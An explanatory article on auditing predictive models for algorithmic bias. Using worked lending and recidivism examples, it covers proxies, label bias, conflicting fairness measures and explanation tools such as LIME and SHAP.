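# Testing AI models for bias through their data, their outputs and explanation tools

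## Three places to look for bias in a model

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to score people, for example on how likely they are to repay a loan, how well they would do in a job or how likely they are to reoffend. A developer makes such a model by running a learning program on records of past cases until the model predicts new cases well. Some organisations now also use language models for this work, which take in the text of a CV or case file and produce a written recommendation.

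Algorithmic bias is a systematic disadvantage to a group of people in a model's outputs. The groups that matter most in law and ethics share a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability for which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. The disadvantage can come from the data or from how people later used it. Abeba Birhane, in a 2026 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, counts every stage as a possible source, from framing the problem to releasing the model.

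Testers can look for bias in three places. A data check examines the records that went into the model, and an outcome check examines the predictions or decisions that came out. The third place is the model itself, but often nobody outside the company can read it, either because the company keeps it secret or because it has too many parts to follow. Such a model is called a black box because testers can see its outputs but not its workings. They can still use explanation tools, which estimate from outside the model which inputs drove an output.

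Statisticians and moralists use the word "bias" differently. To a statistician, it means error that leans one way. NIST, the US standards agency, contrasts it in 2022 guidance with random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias more broadly as deviation from a standard, which can be statistical, legal or moral. It cites figures in which women made up 7.8% of US aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions deviate from the population. The percentages alone can't settle whether either deviation is a moral problem, because that depends on how it came about and on what the distribution of jobs ought to be. A model may also be biased by a statistical standard but not by a moral one. For example, a developer building a model to allocate healthcare might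 train it on data that deliberately misdescribe the present population, because the present population reflects an injustice the developer does not want to prolong.

### A lender that never asks about group

Take a lender with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The model has two inputs, income and postcode. Write I = 1 for a high income and P = 1 for a good postcode, and 0 otherwise. Half of each group has a high income. Good postcodes are another matter: 80% of group A live in one, against 20% of group B. Within each group income and postcode are independent, so a high earner is no likelier than a low earner to have a good postcode. The model computes

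score = 0.2 + 0.4I + 0.2P + 0.2IP

where the last term is a bonus for applicants who have both advantages. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.7 or more.

| Income | Postcode | Score | Decision | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | 1.0 | Approve | 40 | 10 |
| High | Poor | 0.6 | Refuse | 10 | 40 |
| Low | Good | 0.4 | Refuse | 40 | 10 |
| Low | Poor | 0.2 | Refuse | 10 | 40 |

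The simplest outcome check is to compare approval rates. The selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, is 40% for A and 10% for B. Dividing B's rate by that of the most favoured group, A, gives an impact ratio of 0.25. US federal guidelines on hiring, which NIST quotes, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. This example concerns lending rather than hiring, but its ratio is far below that threshold. If approval were unrelated to group, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

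Error rates, unlike selection rates, take account of who would have repaid. If "positive" means a person who would repay, the false negative rate is the share of such people whom the lender refuses, and the false positive rate is the share of people who would default whom the lender approves. Suppose that the score equals each applicant's true chance of repaying. Then about 64 people in group A and 46 in group B would repay. The lender refuses 24 of the 64, a false negative rate of 37.5%, and 36 of the 46, a rate of 78%. The false positive rate is zero for both groups, since everyone with a score of 1.0 repays. Some assumption like this is necessary because a real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), warn that people who predict loan default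 commonly call default the "positive" outcome. That swaps the names of the two error rates, so anyone reading an audit should check which convention it uses.

The tester now knows the size of the gap but not its source. Suppose the formula is secret. According to Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, an auditor in credit scoring or hiring typically has the inputs, the protected attributes and the resulting ranking, but not the scoring function. The auditor can still experiment. A high earner with a poor postcode scores 0.6 and is refused, but changing only the postcode raises the score to 1.0. Many explanation tools do something similar systematically and return a feature attribution, a number for each input's contribution to the output. High incomes are equally common in the two groups, so the whole difference between their average scores comes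 from postcode, and Shapley values (each input's average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed) attribute it to postcode.

A loan officer who reads "postcode" in that explanation may see nothing wrong with it, since house prices vary by postcode and defaults may too. The explanation doesn't mention group, because group is not an input. Finding the link between postcode and group requires a data check. In the applicants' records, 80 of the 100 people with a good postcode belong to A. Somebody who guessed each applicant's group from postcode alone would be right 160 times out of 200, while guessing from income would be no better than tossing a coin.

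### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

The lender has already tried the most obvious remedy, leaving group out of the model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. It fails here because postcode is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute.

A proxy is easy to spot when a model has only two inputs, but real datasets have hundreds, which makes the problem worse. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time of writing were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such visit reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, but a whole browsing history of equally faint signals can reveal a good deal. If a developer removes a protected attribute that a model relied on, the retrained model will tend to reconstruct that information from the other inputs and make essentially the same decisions as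 before. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) borrows two terms for this. A simple proxy is a single feature linked to the protected attribute, such as the postcode in the lender example. A complex proxy is a set of features linked to it only in combination, so a tester who checks the inputs one at a time can miss it.

Testers can catch complex proxies by trying to predict the protected attribute from all the other data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) does this for several datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. It scores each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a dataset for predicting income, and 0.69 for race in Compas, a dataset on reoffending. On the same measure, the lender's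 postcode would score 0.80.

Deleting group membership can also cause harm. *Classification* points out that some medical treatments legitimately depend on race, where race correlates with an underlying cause, and a model forced to ignore it can harm the patient. Deletion can also make bias harder to find, because both the approval count and the comparison of postcode with group need a record of who belongs to which group. If a lender deletes group from its files altogether, and not just from the model's inputs, any discrimination remains and the lender can no longer use these tests to detect it.

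US law distinguishes two ways a decision can disadvantage a group. Disparate treatment, in NIST's summary, means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a practice is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a group. A model that uses race as an input directly raises the question of disparate treatment. The lender's model looks like a case of disparate impact, though *Now You See Me Now You Don't* notes that one can also argue there is disparate treatment when a neutral feature carries the same information as the protected one.

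How far that argument goes depends on what makes something a proxy, which philosophers and lawyers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* sets out four accounts. On the first, a feature is a proxy if it correlates strongly with a protected attribute. A stricter account requires that the feature predict the outcome only because of that correlation, which would exclude postcode, since it also reflects wealth. A historical account counts postcode as a proxy for race, because past housing discrimination is part of the reason the two correlate. On the last, a feature is a proxy only if the decision-maker chose it in order to select by group. Data checks in practice measure correlation, because a table of applicants can show it. History and intention need other evidence, and a high proxy score does not by itself establish whether the lender has done wrong.

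### How the flaw gets into the data

Data bias is a systematic flaw that disadvantages a group. The flaw can be in who is in the data, what someone measured or how someone labelled the cases, and each kind needs a different fix. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer who finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and who reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague tries the same fix on a model that rates female job candidates poorly, but it has no effect. That model's data consisted of human ratings, and the raters had marked women down, so collecting more ratings from them only repeated the prejudice.

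The smile detector's problem was poor sampling. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, is a real example of the same problem. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it did worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Suresh and Guttag add that sampling in exact proportion to the population does not always solve the problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population may still supply too few examples for a model to learn from.

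Measurement goes wrong when the recorded quantity stands in for another and does so less accurately for some groups than for others. A common example is using arrests to measure crime, because the same conduct leads to more arrests in neighbourhoods that police patrol more heavily. When the mismeasured quantity is what the model must predict, as with the job ratings, the result is label bias.

Bias can also come from accurate data, and cleaning the data will not remove it. In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so a search engine that returned 5% women for "CEO" would be accurate. Black Americans have on average less wealth and income than white Americans, and a bank that scores applicants accurately on both will approve fewer of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection to this as one of compounding injustice, because if earlier discrimination caused the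 difference, the bank carries that injustice into a new domain.

Ceccon and colleagues tested whether regulators and researchers are right to worry most about sampling by deliberately damaging training data. They took five datasets of tables and two of medical images, removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training portion or changed some of their favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and then tested the models on an undamaged portion. The models never received the protected attribute. On the Adult dataset, the model recognised high earners less often among women than among men, by 8 percentage points. Removing 80% of the women from training widened that gap to 9 points. Changing the labels of 20% of the high-earning women widened it to 21 points, and changing all of them widened it to 55.

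On Compas, by contrast, even changing every favourable label in the disadvantaged group made no significant difference, apparently because the proxies are weak. A model that cannot distinguish the groups using its other inputs cannot learn to lower its predictions for just one of them, so false labels lower its predictions for everybody. With strong proxies, it can learn to lower them for one group. If past staff at the lender had wrongly recorded members of B as bad payers, a new model would have learned to repeat their error through postcode.

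Despite this result, sampling can still do harm. With no women in training, the gap on Adult rose to 21 points, and in one set of chest X-rays it rose from 1 point to 6. The "undamaged" test data were also random samples of the original datasets, so they kept whatever prejudice the labels already contained. Still, the comparison is a good reason to check more than how many people from each group are in the data.

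### Bias from choices made after the data

Developers and users make many choices after the data are collected, and several of these can disadvantage a group, so testing only the data can miss bias. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, examines the popular view that data can be biased but algorithms themselves cannot. Stinson argues that this claim is unclear until someone says what "algorithms themselves" are and which sense of bias is meant, and shows how statistical biases can lead to morally important ones.

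Bias can come from a model's objective, its method or its use. If a learning program counts every error equally and one group is small, it will do best overall by getting the large group right, as Birhane's entry explains. The method can cause bias when one model is used for groups that differ. Doctors monitor diabetes with a blood measure called HbA1c, whose levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex. Suresh and Guttag note that a single model for all patients may therefore suit none of the groups well, even when each is equally represented in the data. Use matters too. Courts have used tools meant to predict reoffending to help decide how long a sentence should be, a question for which nobody had tested them.

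The choice of threshold is the easiest to see in the lender's case. If the lender lowers the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5, it approves every high earner and nobody else, 50 people from each group, for an impact ratio of 1. If it lowers the cut-off again to 0.3, it approves 90 people from A and 60 from B, for a ratio of 0.67. The applicants, the formula and the link between postcode and group are the same in all three versions, so a data check or an attribution of the score would give identical results for each. The lender can fairly be held responsible for the cut-off, rather than the algorithm, but only the count of approvals shows the effect of changing it.

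## Why data checks and outcome checks can each miss unfair treatment

A data check could not detect the harm the lender caused by moving its cut-off. But many outcome checks compare a model's decisions with records of what people later did, and those records can be wrong.

### Wrong records, no measured errors

Suppose a lender made loans to 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and 50 people in each group repaid. Its staff gave late payers in A a few weeks' grace but marked late payers in B as defaulters at once, so the records show 50 repayers in A and only 25 in B. If a model trained on these records reproduces them exactly, it approves 50 people in A and 25 in B.

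An auditor who tests the model against the records finds that both error rates are zero in both groups, because the model approves everyone listed as a repayer and refuses everyone listed as a defaulter. But the model actually refuses 25 of the 50 good payers in B, a false negative rate of 50%. A data check that only counted people would also miss this, since each group has 100 records.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how far hidden cases like these 25 can move an error rate. Let TP be the share of a group whom the records list as repayers and the model approves, and FN the share whom the records list as repayers and the model refuses. Let α be the share who repaid but whom the records list as defaulters. The true false negative rate then lies between

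FN / (FN + TP + α) and (FN + α) / (FN + TP + α).

For group B, FN is 0 while TP and α are both 0.25, which gives a range from 0 to 0.5. The true rate is at the top of the range because the model refuses all the hidden repayers. A real auditor does not know α, but can try several values to see how large α must be before the verdict changes.

Fogliato and colleagues were thinking of arrest records used as a measure of reoffending. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing matter much less. So α could be large for one offence and close to zero for another. A US health algorithm had a similar flaw because it predicted patients' costs instead of their needs.

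Wrong labels can make a model look fairer as it becomes less fair, so a developer who tries to reduce the measured gap between groups could increase the real one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline regions in pictures, trained on outlines that the researchers had corrupted for one group. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75% on a dataset of celebrity faces, the gap in accuracy between the groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the corrupted outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the correct ones.

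More records on B from the same staff would not help, just as more ratings did not help the female job candidates. Ceccon and colleagues also compared training on the whole disadvantaged group with training on none of it, after changing 20% of the group's favourable labels. The gap between groups was smaller in six of eight comparisons when they left the disadvantaged group out, but five of those six differences were smaller than the variation between runs. This is weak evidence that leaving the group out helps, but better evidence that adding badly labelled people does little good.

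### One gap, two explanations

Comparing approval rates does reveal a gap between the groups. The model approves 50% of A and 25% of B, an impact ratio of 0.5. But the figures would be the same if the records were right and only 25 people in B had repaid.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that people who disagree about fair algorithms are often making different assumptions about how the recorded data relate to the trait that ought to decide the matter, such as an applicant's reliability. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data describe the trait accurately. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have the same distribution of the trait, so any difference between them in the data comes from how people recorded it.

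"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim. A college might accept that two groups of applicants differ in attainment today, attribute the difference to their schools, and decide that admissions should disregard it. Data could not refute that position, because it is a view about what applicants should be held responsible for. A data check can test the factual claim, however. The lender's auditor could ask for the bank statements of the 75 people in B whom the records list as defaulters, and would find that 25 of them had paid. The approval figures alone would not reveal this error.

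Accurate records don't fully solve the problem. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two lenders with identical outcomes. The first scores applicants on their financial record, then adds points for belonging to one group or for something that reveals group membership, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. The second scores applicants on wealth alone, in a market where wealth fully determines the chance of repaying and one group has more wealth. With suitable numbers (in both cases 88% of one group repay and 12% of the other), the score, group and repayment record have exactly the same joint distribution for both lenders.

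Any test that uses only those three quantities must therefore pass both lenders or fail both, even though the first seems to profile people by group and the second does not. Access to the inputs hardly helps by itself. For example, the wealth column could equal the financial-record column plus the group column, and an auditor could not tell from the numbers alone which of them drives repayment. The auditor also has to know what the columns mean and how they came about.

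### Balanced records, unequal decisions

Now suppose a lender's records are accurate. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay. The model's only input is a credit bureau file. Everyone in A has a file, and the files correctly show who would repay. Nobody in B has one, because their previous lenders never reported to the bureau. The model scores a good file 1, a bad file 0 and a missing file 0.5, which is the best it can do with this input.

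With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender approves 50 people in A and nobody in B. A data check that compared the groups' sizes, repayment rates and label accuracy would find nothing wrong. A search for proxies would find that having a file reveals an applicant's group, but it could not show who is harmed. If the lender lowered the cut-off to 0.4, it would approve all 100 people in B, including 50 who would default, and still only 50 in A.

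Experiments with pictures suggest that the same is true of real data. Bahiru, Sinshaw and Moges (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, examined five collections of faces and trained identical models on the two most balanced. Both models still misclassified women more often than men. Even those two collections under-represented some combinations of age, race and sex, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of balance. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) suggests why full balance may be impossible. Researchers can select pictures so that men and women appear about equally often with each labelled object, but they cannot balance everything that nobody labelled.

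Both lenders put B at a disadvantage, and an auditor who saw only their decisions might recommend the same remedy for both. But the lender with wrong records needs to correct them, while the lender with missing files has correct records and needs another source of information about B, such as rent payments. An auditor can use the decisions to find out whether anybody needs a remedy and how many people the problem affects, then use the data to help choose the remedy.

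### Reasonable measures that conflict

An outcome check also needs a measure, and the obvious candidates can contradict one another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows this with a tool that labels defendants as high or low risk. The "positive" outcome here is reoffending. Four quantities describe how the tool performs in a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
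- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool correctly labels Np(1 − FNR) of them high risk. Those people make up a fraction PPV of all the high-risk labels. The false positives make up the rest, so there are Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV of them. Dividing by the number of non-reoffenders, N(1 − p), gives

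FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Take a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, with 100 people in each group:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 30 | 18 |
| Non-reoffenders | 50 | 70 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 20 | 12 |
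| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

In both groups, a person labelled high-risk has a 60% chance of reoffending. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get that label in the first group as in the second. If judges gave everyone labelled high-risk 12 months in prison and everyone else none, non-reoffenders in the first group would serve on average 2.7 months more than those in the second. The same conflict was behind the public dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use. Critics pointed to its unequal error rates, and defenders pointed to its equal predictive value.

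A developer can choose which of the three measures to let differ between the groups, but every choice has a drawback. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 0.17 at the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. If the developer instead gave the second group the first group's error rates, 0.40 for both kinds, a high-risk label would mean a 60% chance of reoffending in the first group and 39% in the second. Chouldechova thinks that letting the PPV differ may sometimes be the best option. One way is to set a different cut-off for each group, which again raises the legal question of disparate treatment.

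The same conflict arises when a model gives people probability scores instead of dividing them into high and low risk. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set three conditions for such scores. The first is calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 0.7, 70% should turn out positive. The other two are balance conditions. People who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who turn out negative. They prove that no method of scoring, whether by humans or software, can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

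The proof is short. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who turn out positive. If the negatives average a score of x and the positives a score of y, then

(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the groups have different values of p, the only solution for both groups is x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction.

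When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily meet any of them. The lender with missing files has equal base rates and calibrated scores, but its good payers have an average score of 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. It could meet all three conditions by scoring everybody 0.5, though that would make the model useless.

Adding more measures also cannot establish that a model is fair in every respect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness measures and still violate another one, even when the groups have equal base rates. This is because each measure compares one average across the groups, and two different distributions can agree on any finite number of averages. However, the violated measure may be one that nobody has a moral reason to care about.

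### What each measure protects

"The outputs are fair" is therefore an incomplete claim until the speaker names a measure, and choosing one means deciding whose complaint matters most.

Equal selection rates are a useful measure when the recorded outcomes aren't trusted, because the measure does not use them. It was the only measure that revealed a gap at the lender whose staff mismarked late payers. Ceccon and colleagues consider it especially relevant to hiring, credit and criminal justice for this reason. Chouldechova accepts it for jobs and college places but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Hardt and colleagues object to it more generally. A lender could satisfy it by approving the good payers in A and an equal number of bad payers in B. If the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor would fail the test. Ferrara adds that a model can favour a group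 on one input and penalise it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the totals.

Equal error rates protect people who behave alike from different treatment. A defendant who will not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a worse score than a similar defendant from another group. Hardt and colleagues propose two versions: "equalized odds", which requires both error rates to match across groups, and "equal opportunity", which requires only that people who merit the good outcome have the same chance of getting it. At the lender with missing files, every good payer in A gets a loan, so under equal opportunity the lender would have to approve everybody in B and bear 50 defaults. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it gives the lender a reason to find better information about B. Equalized odds would be even harsher on the lender, which would have to ignore what it knows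 about A because it can't tell good payers from bad in B.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimated the cost of fairness rules to a hypothetical lender using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. With one cut-off for all races, the lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. It kept 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under equal selection rates. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both compare error rates, which are calculated from records of who defaulted, so flaws in those records can make both measures misleading.

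Calibration ensures that a given score signals the same risk in each group. If a score of 0.7 signalled a higher risk in one group than in the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to read the score differently depending on the defendant's group. But calibration permits vague scores. The lender with missing files, for example, is perfectly calibrated but refuses every good payer in B.

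Any of these measures can produce false alarms when groups are small. If a lender approved half of all applicants regardless of group, and each of two groups had 20 applicants, its impact ratio would fall below four-fifths about 46% of the time by chance alone. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size rather than fixed thresholds like this one.

### When the conflict shrinks

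The theorems assume that the data, the model's accuracy and the consequences of a decision are fixed, but developers and institutions can sometimes change all three.

Better accuracy reduces the combined total of miscalibration between groups and the two kinds of imbalance. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) calculate this total for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, weighting each part by how many people it affects and how far the groups overlap there. The total equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the positives and its share of the negatives, so halving the squared error would halve the total. In the reoffending example, that difference is 0.21, because the first group supplies 62.5% of the reoffenders and 41.7% of the non-reoffenders.

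That total can be misleading because unfairness in opposite directions cancels out. For the lender with missing files, the total is zero because good payers in B score 0.5 lower than good payers in A, while bad payers in B score 0.5 higher than bad payers in A. The higher scores for bad payers don't help the 50 good payers whom the lender refuses.

Small violations may also be tolerable. Elzayn and Goldin cite 2023 work by Bell and colleagues, which found that allowing them can make it feasible to satisfy several measures approximately, especially with an accurate model. However, Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the permitted violations shrink towards zero, the data must come close to allowing perfect prediction or to having equal base rates.

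Institutions can also change what a decision does to people. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider cases where the penalty affects whether people choose to comply with a rule. Their scheme first equalises the error rates by randomly altering some classifications. It then adjusts the penalty for each group until both comply at the same rate. This makes the base rates equal, so by Chouldechova's identity the predictive values match too. But two people with the same classification may pay different fines because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, and they leave open whether it is acceptable. The scheme only works when people can choose the outcome, so it could not equalise the rates of an inherited disease.

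When the gap in base rates comes from faulty records, as it did at the lender whose staff mismarked late payers, correcting the data can remove the conflict, but the unfairness may remain. Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed the COMPAS data, assuming that 12% of the white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, which would make the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants equal. Under most assumptions about which defendants these were, the gaps between the groups were wider than in the arrest records. At the cut-off they studied, none of these assumptions made both error rates equal across the groups.

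## How explanation tools question a black-box model

Explanation tools change a model's inputs and record how the outputs change. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call such tools model-agnostic because a tester can apply them to any model without examining its internal workings. They also call an explanation global if it describes the model's general behaviour and local if it concerns a single prediction. Five tools are in common use.

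| Tool | Question | Scope | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does the model lose without this input's information? | Whole model | Past cases with recorded outcomes |
| Partial dependence | How does the average score change as this input changes? | Whole model | Past cases, with or without outcomes |
| LIME | Which inputs matter for people similar to this one? | One person | A measure of similarity |
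| Shapley values (SHAP) | How much did each input move this person's score away from the average? | One person | A set of people to compare with |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that would alter the decision? | One person | A measure of how big a change is |

All five tools also require running the model on altered records, sometimes thousands of them, which a developer can do easily but a refused applicant usually can't do at all.

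### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 in his work on random forests, models that combine many decision trees. *Permutation feature importance*, a guide from the widely used software library scikit-learn, sets out the steps. The tester measures the model's accuracy on past cases, then shuffles one column, such as postcode, so that each person gets somebody else's value while the rest of the record stays the same. The fall in accuracy is that input's importance. Because shuffling is random, the tester repeats it several times and averages the results.

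The lender that scores applicants on income and postcode approves anyone with a score of 0.7 or more, and we again assume that each score equals the applicant's true chance of repaying. Its decisions are right for 140 of the 200 applicants (70%), because all 50 people it approves repay and 90 of the 150 it refuses would have defaulted. Shuffling the postcodes reduces the number of right decisions to 120 on average (60%), and shuffling the incomes reduces it to 110 (55%). Postcode therefore has an importance of 10 percentage points, and income 15.

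These figures are only as reliable as the outcome records. If staff recorded late payers incorrectly, an input could have high importance because it helped the model reproduce their mistake.

Correlated inputs cause another problem, a serious one for anyone looking for proxies. If two columns carry much the same information, the model can still get it from one after the tester shuffles the other, so both can look unimportant. scikit-learn's guide shows this with a model of breast cancer data, where the results could be misread as showing that no input mattered. If postcode, surname and shopping history all reveal ethnicity, each may look harmless by itself. A tester who suspects this can shuffle all three together.

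*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) expresses the result of this method as a ratio called model reliance, the model's average error after the shuffle divided by its average error before. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the shuffled feature, and a value of 2 means the error doubles. Using squared error, the lender's model has a reliance of 1.31 on postcode and 1.81 on income.

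Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much COMPAS relies on race and sex, but its formula is a trade secret and they could not run it on shuffled records. Instead, they looked for substitute models that could predict the public COMPAS scores for violent reoffending of 3,373 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. Many models may predict these scores about equally well while relying on different inputs, so the researchers calculated the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a certain type whose error was within about 10% of a reference model's. The range was 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex together, and 1.77 to 3.61 for age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony.

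Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in COMPAS scores, and possibly none. This assumes that at least one of the substitute models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. They also treat prior offences as a legitimate input, although they acknowledge that prior convictions can be a proxy for race where police arrest one group more often.

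To calculate partial dependence, the tester gives everyone in the data the same value of one input, leaves their other inputs unchanged, and averages the model's scores. The tester then repeats this for each value of the input. This doesn't require outcomes. If every applicant to the lender had a good postcode, the average score would be 0.70, and if everyone had a poor one, it would be 0.40. The same calculation for income gives 0.80 and 0.30.

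An average can hide how inputs interact. A good postcode adds 0.4 to a high earner's score but only 0.2 to a low earner's, and the average difference of 0.30 doesn't show this. In a worse case, a hiring model might score women 0.1 below men for sales jobs and 0.1 above them for office jobs. With equal numbers of applicants for each kind of job, the partial dependence on sex would be zero. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) say in *Shapley meets Rawls* that Shapley values have the advantage of taking such interactions into account, because they go through every combination of inputs.

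### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is based on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave simply among records similar to one person's. The tester makes many altered copies of the person's record, runs the model on each, and weights each copy by its similarity to the original. The tester then fits a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum of a few inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, and reports the coefficients as the explanation.

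Formally, if f is the black-box model, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L is the error g makes in imitating f, with each copy weighted by π, its closeness to the original. Ω penalizes complexity, such as using more inputs than a person can easily read.

A high earner with a poor postcode scores 0.60 on the lender's model and is refused. The model has two yes-or-no inputs, so there are only four possible records. If each changed input halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting simple model has coefficients of 0.47 for a high income and 0.33 for a good postcode. If each change cuts the weight to a tenth, the coefficients are 0.42 and 0.38. The lender's model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and neither determines which weighting is correct.

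Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if f is far from linear even for inputs similar to the person's, no simple model like g will describe it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well g imitates f on the altered copies and reporting the result with the explanation.

The best example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, is a model that sorted newsgroup posts into ones about Christianity and ones about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back from training. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone reading the explanation could see that something was wrong. Bias is often harder to spot, because living in a poor postcode can seem a plausible reason for refusing someone a loan.

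### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. To apply it to a model, the tester treats the inputs as the participants and the score as the proceeds. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a version called SHAP, along with software to estimate each input's share. Others had already used Shapley values for individual predictions, but SHAP became the most popular implementation.

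Imagine that the tester knows nothing about an applicant and predicts the average score. The tester then learns the applicant's inputs one at a time and updates the prediction after each. The amount by which an input changes the prediction depends on what the tester already knew, so the Shapley value averages that change over every possible order. For input i it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

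Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average score when the tester knows only the inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The calculation for the high earner with a poor postcode starts from the average score of all applicants, 0.55. Half of all applicants have a good postcode, so someone with a high income and an unknown postcode has an expected score of 0.80, halfway between 1.0 and 0.6. Someone with a poor postcode and an unknown income has an expected score of 0.40. When both inputs are known, the score is 0.60.

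| Order | Change from income | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.80 − 0.55 = +0.25 | 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 |
| Postcode first | 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 | 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15 |
| Average | +0.225 | −0.175 |

The two averages are the Shapley values. They add up to +0.05, which is the difference between this applicant's score and the average.

The lender refused this applicant, but the explanation is positive overall because it compares the score with the average, which is slightly lower, rather than with the cut-off, which is higher. To explain the refusal, a tester can run the same calculation on the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The average is then 0.25, income contributes +0.125 and postcode contributes −0.375. Alternatively, the tester can compare the applicant with an approved applicant who has a high income and a good postcode. Their scores differ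 by 0.40, entirely because of postcode.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that all attribution methods depend on choices like these and that anyone who publishes an attribution should state them. Different choices also help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods to four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

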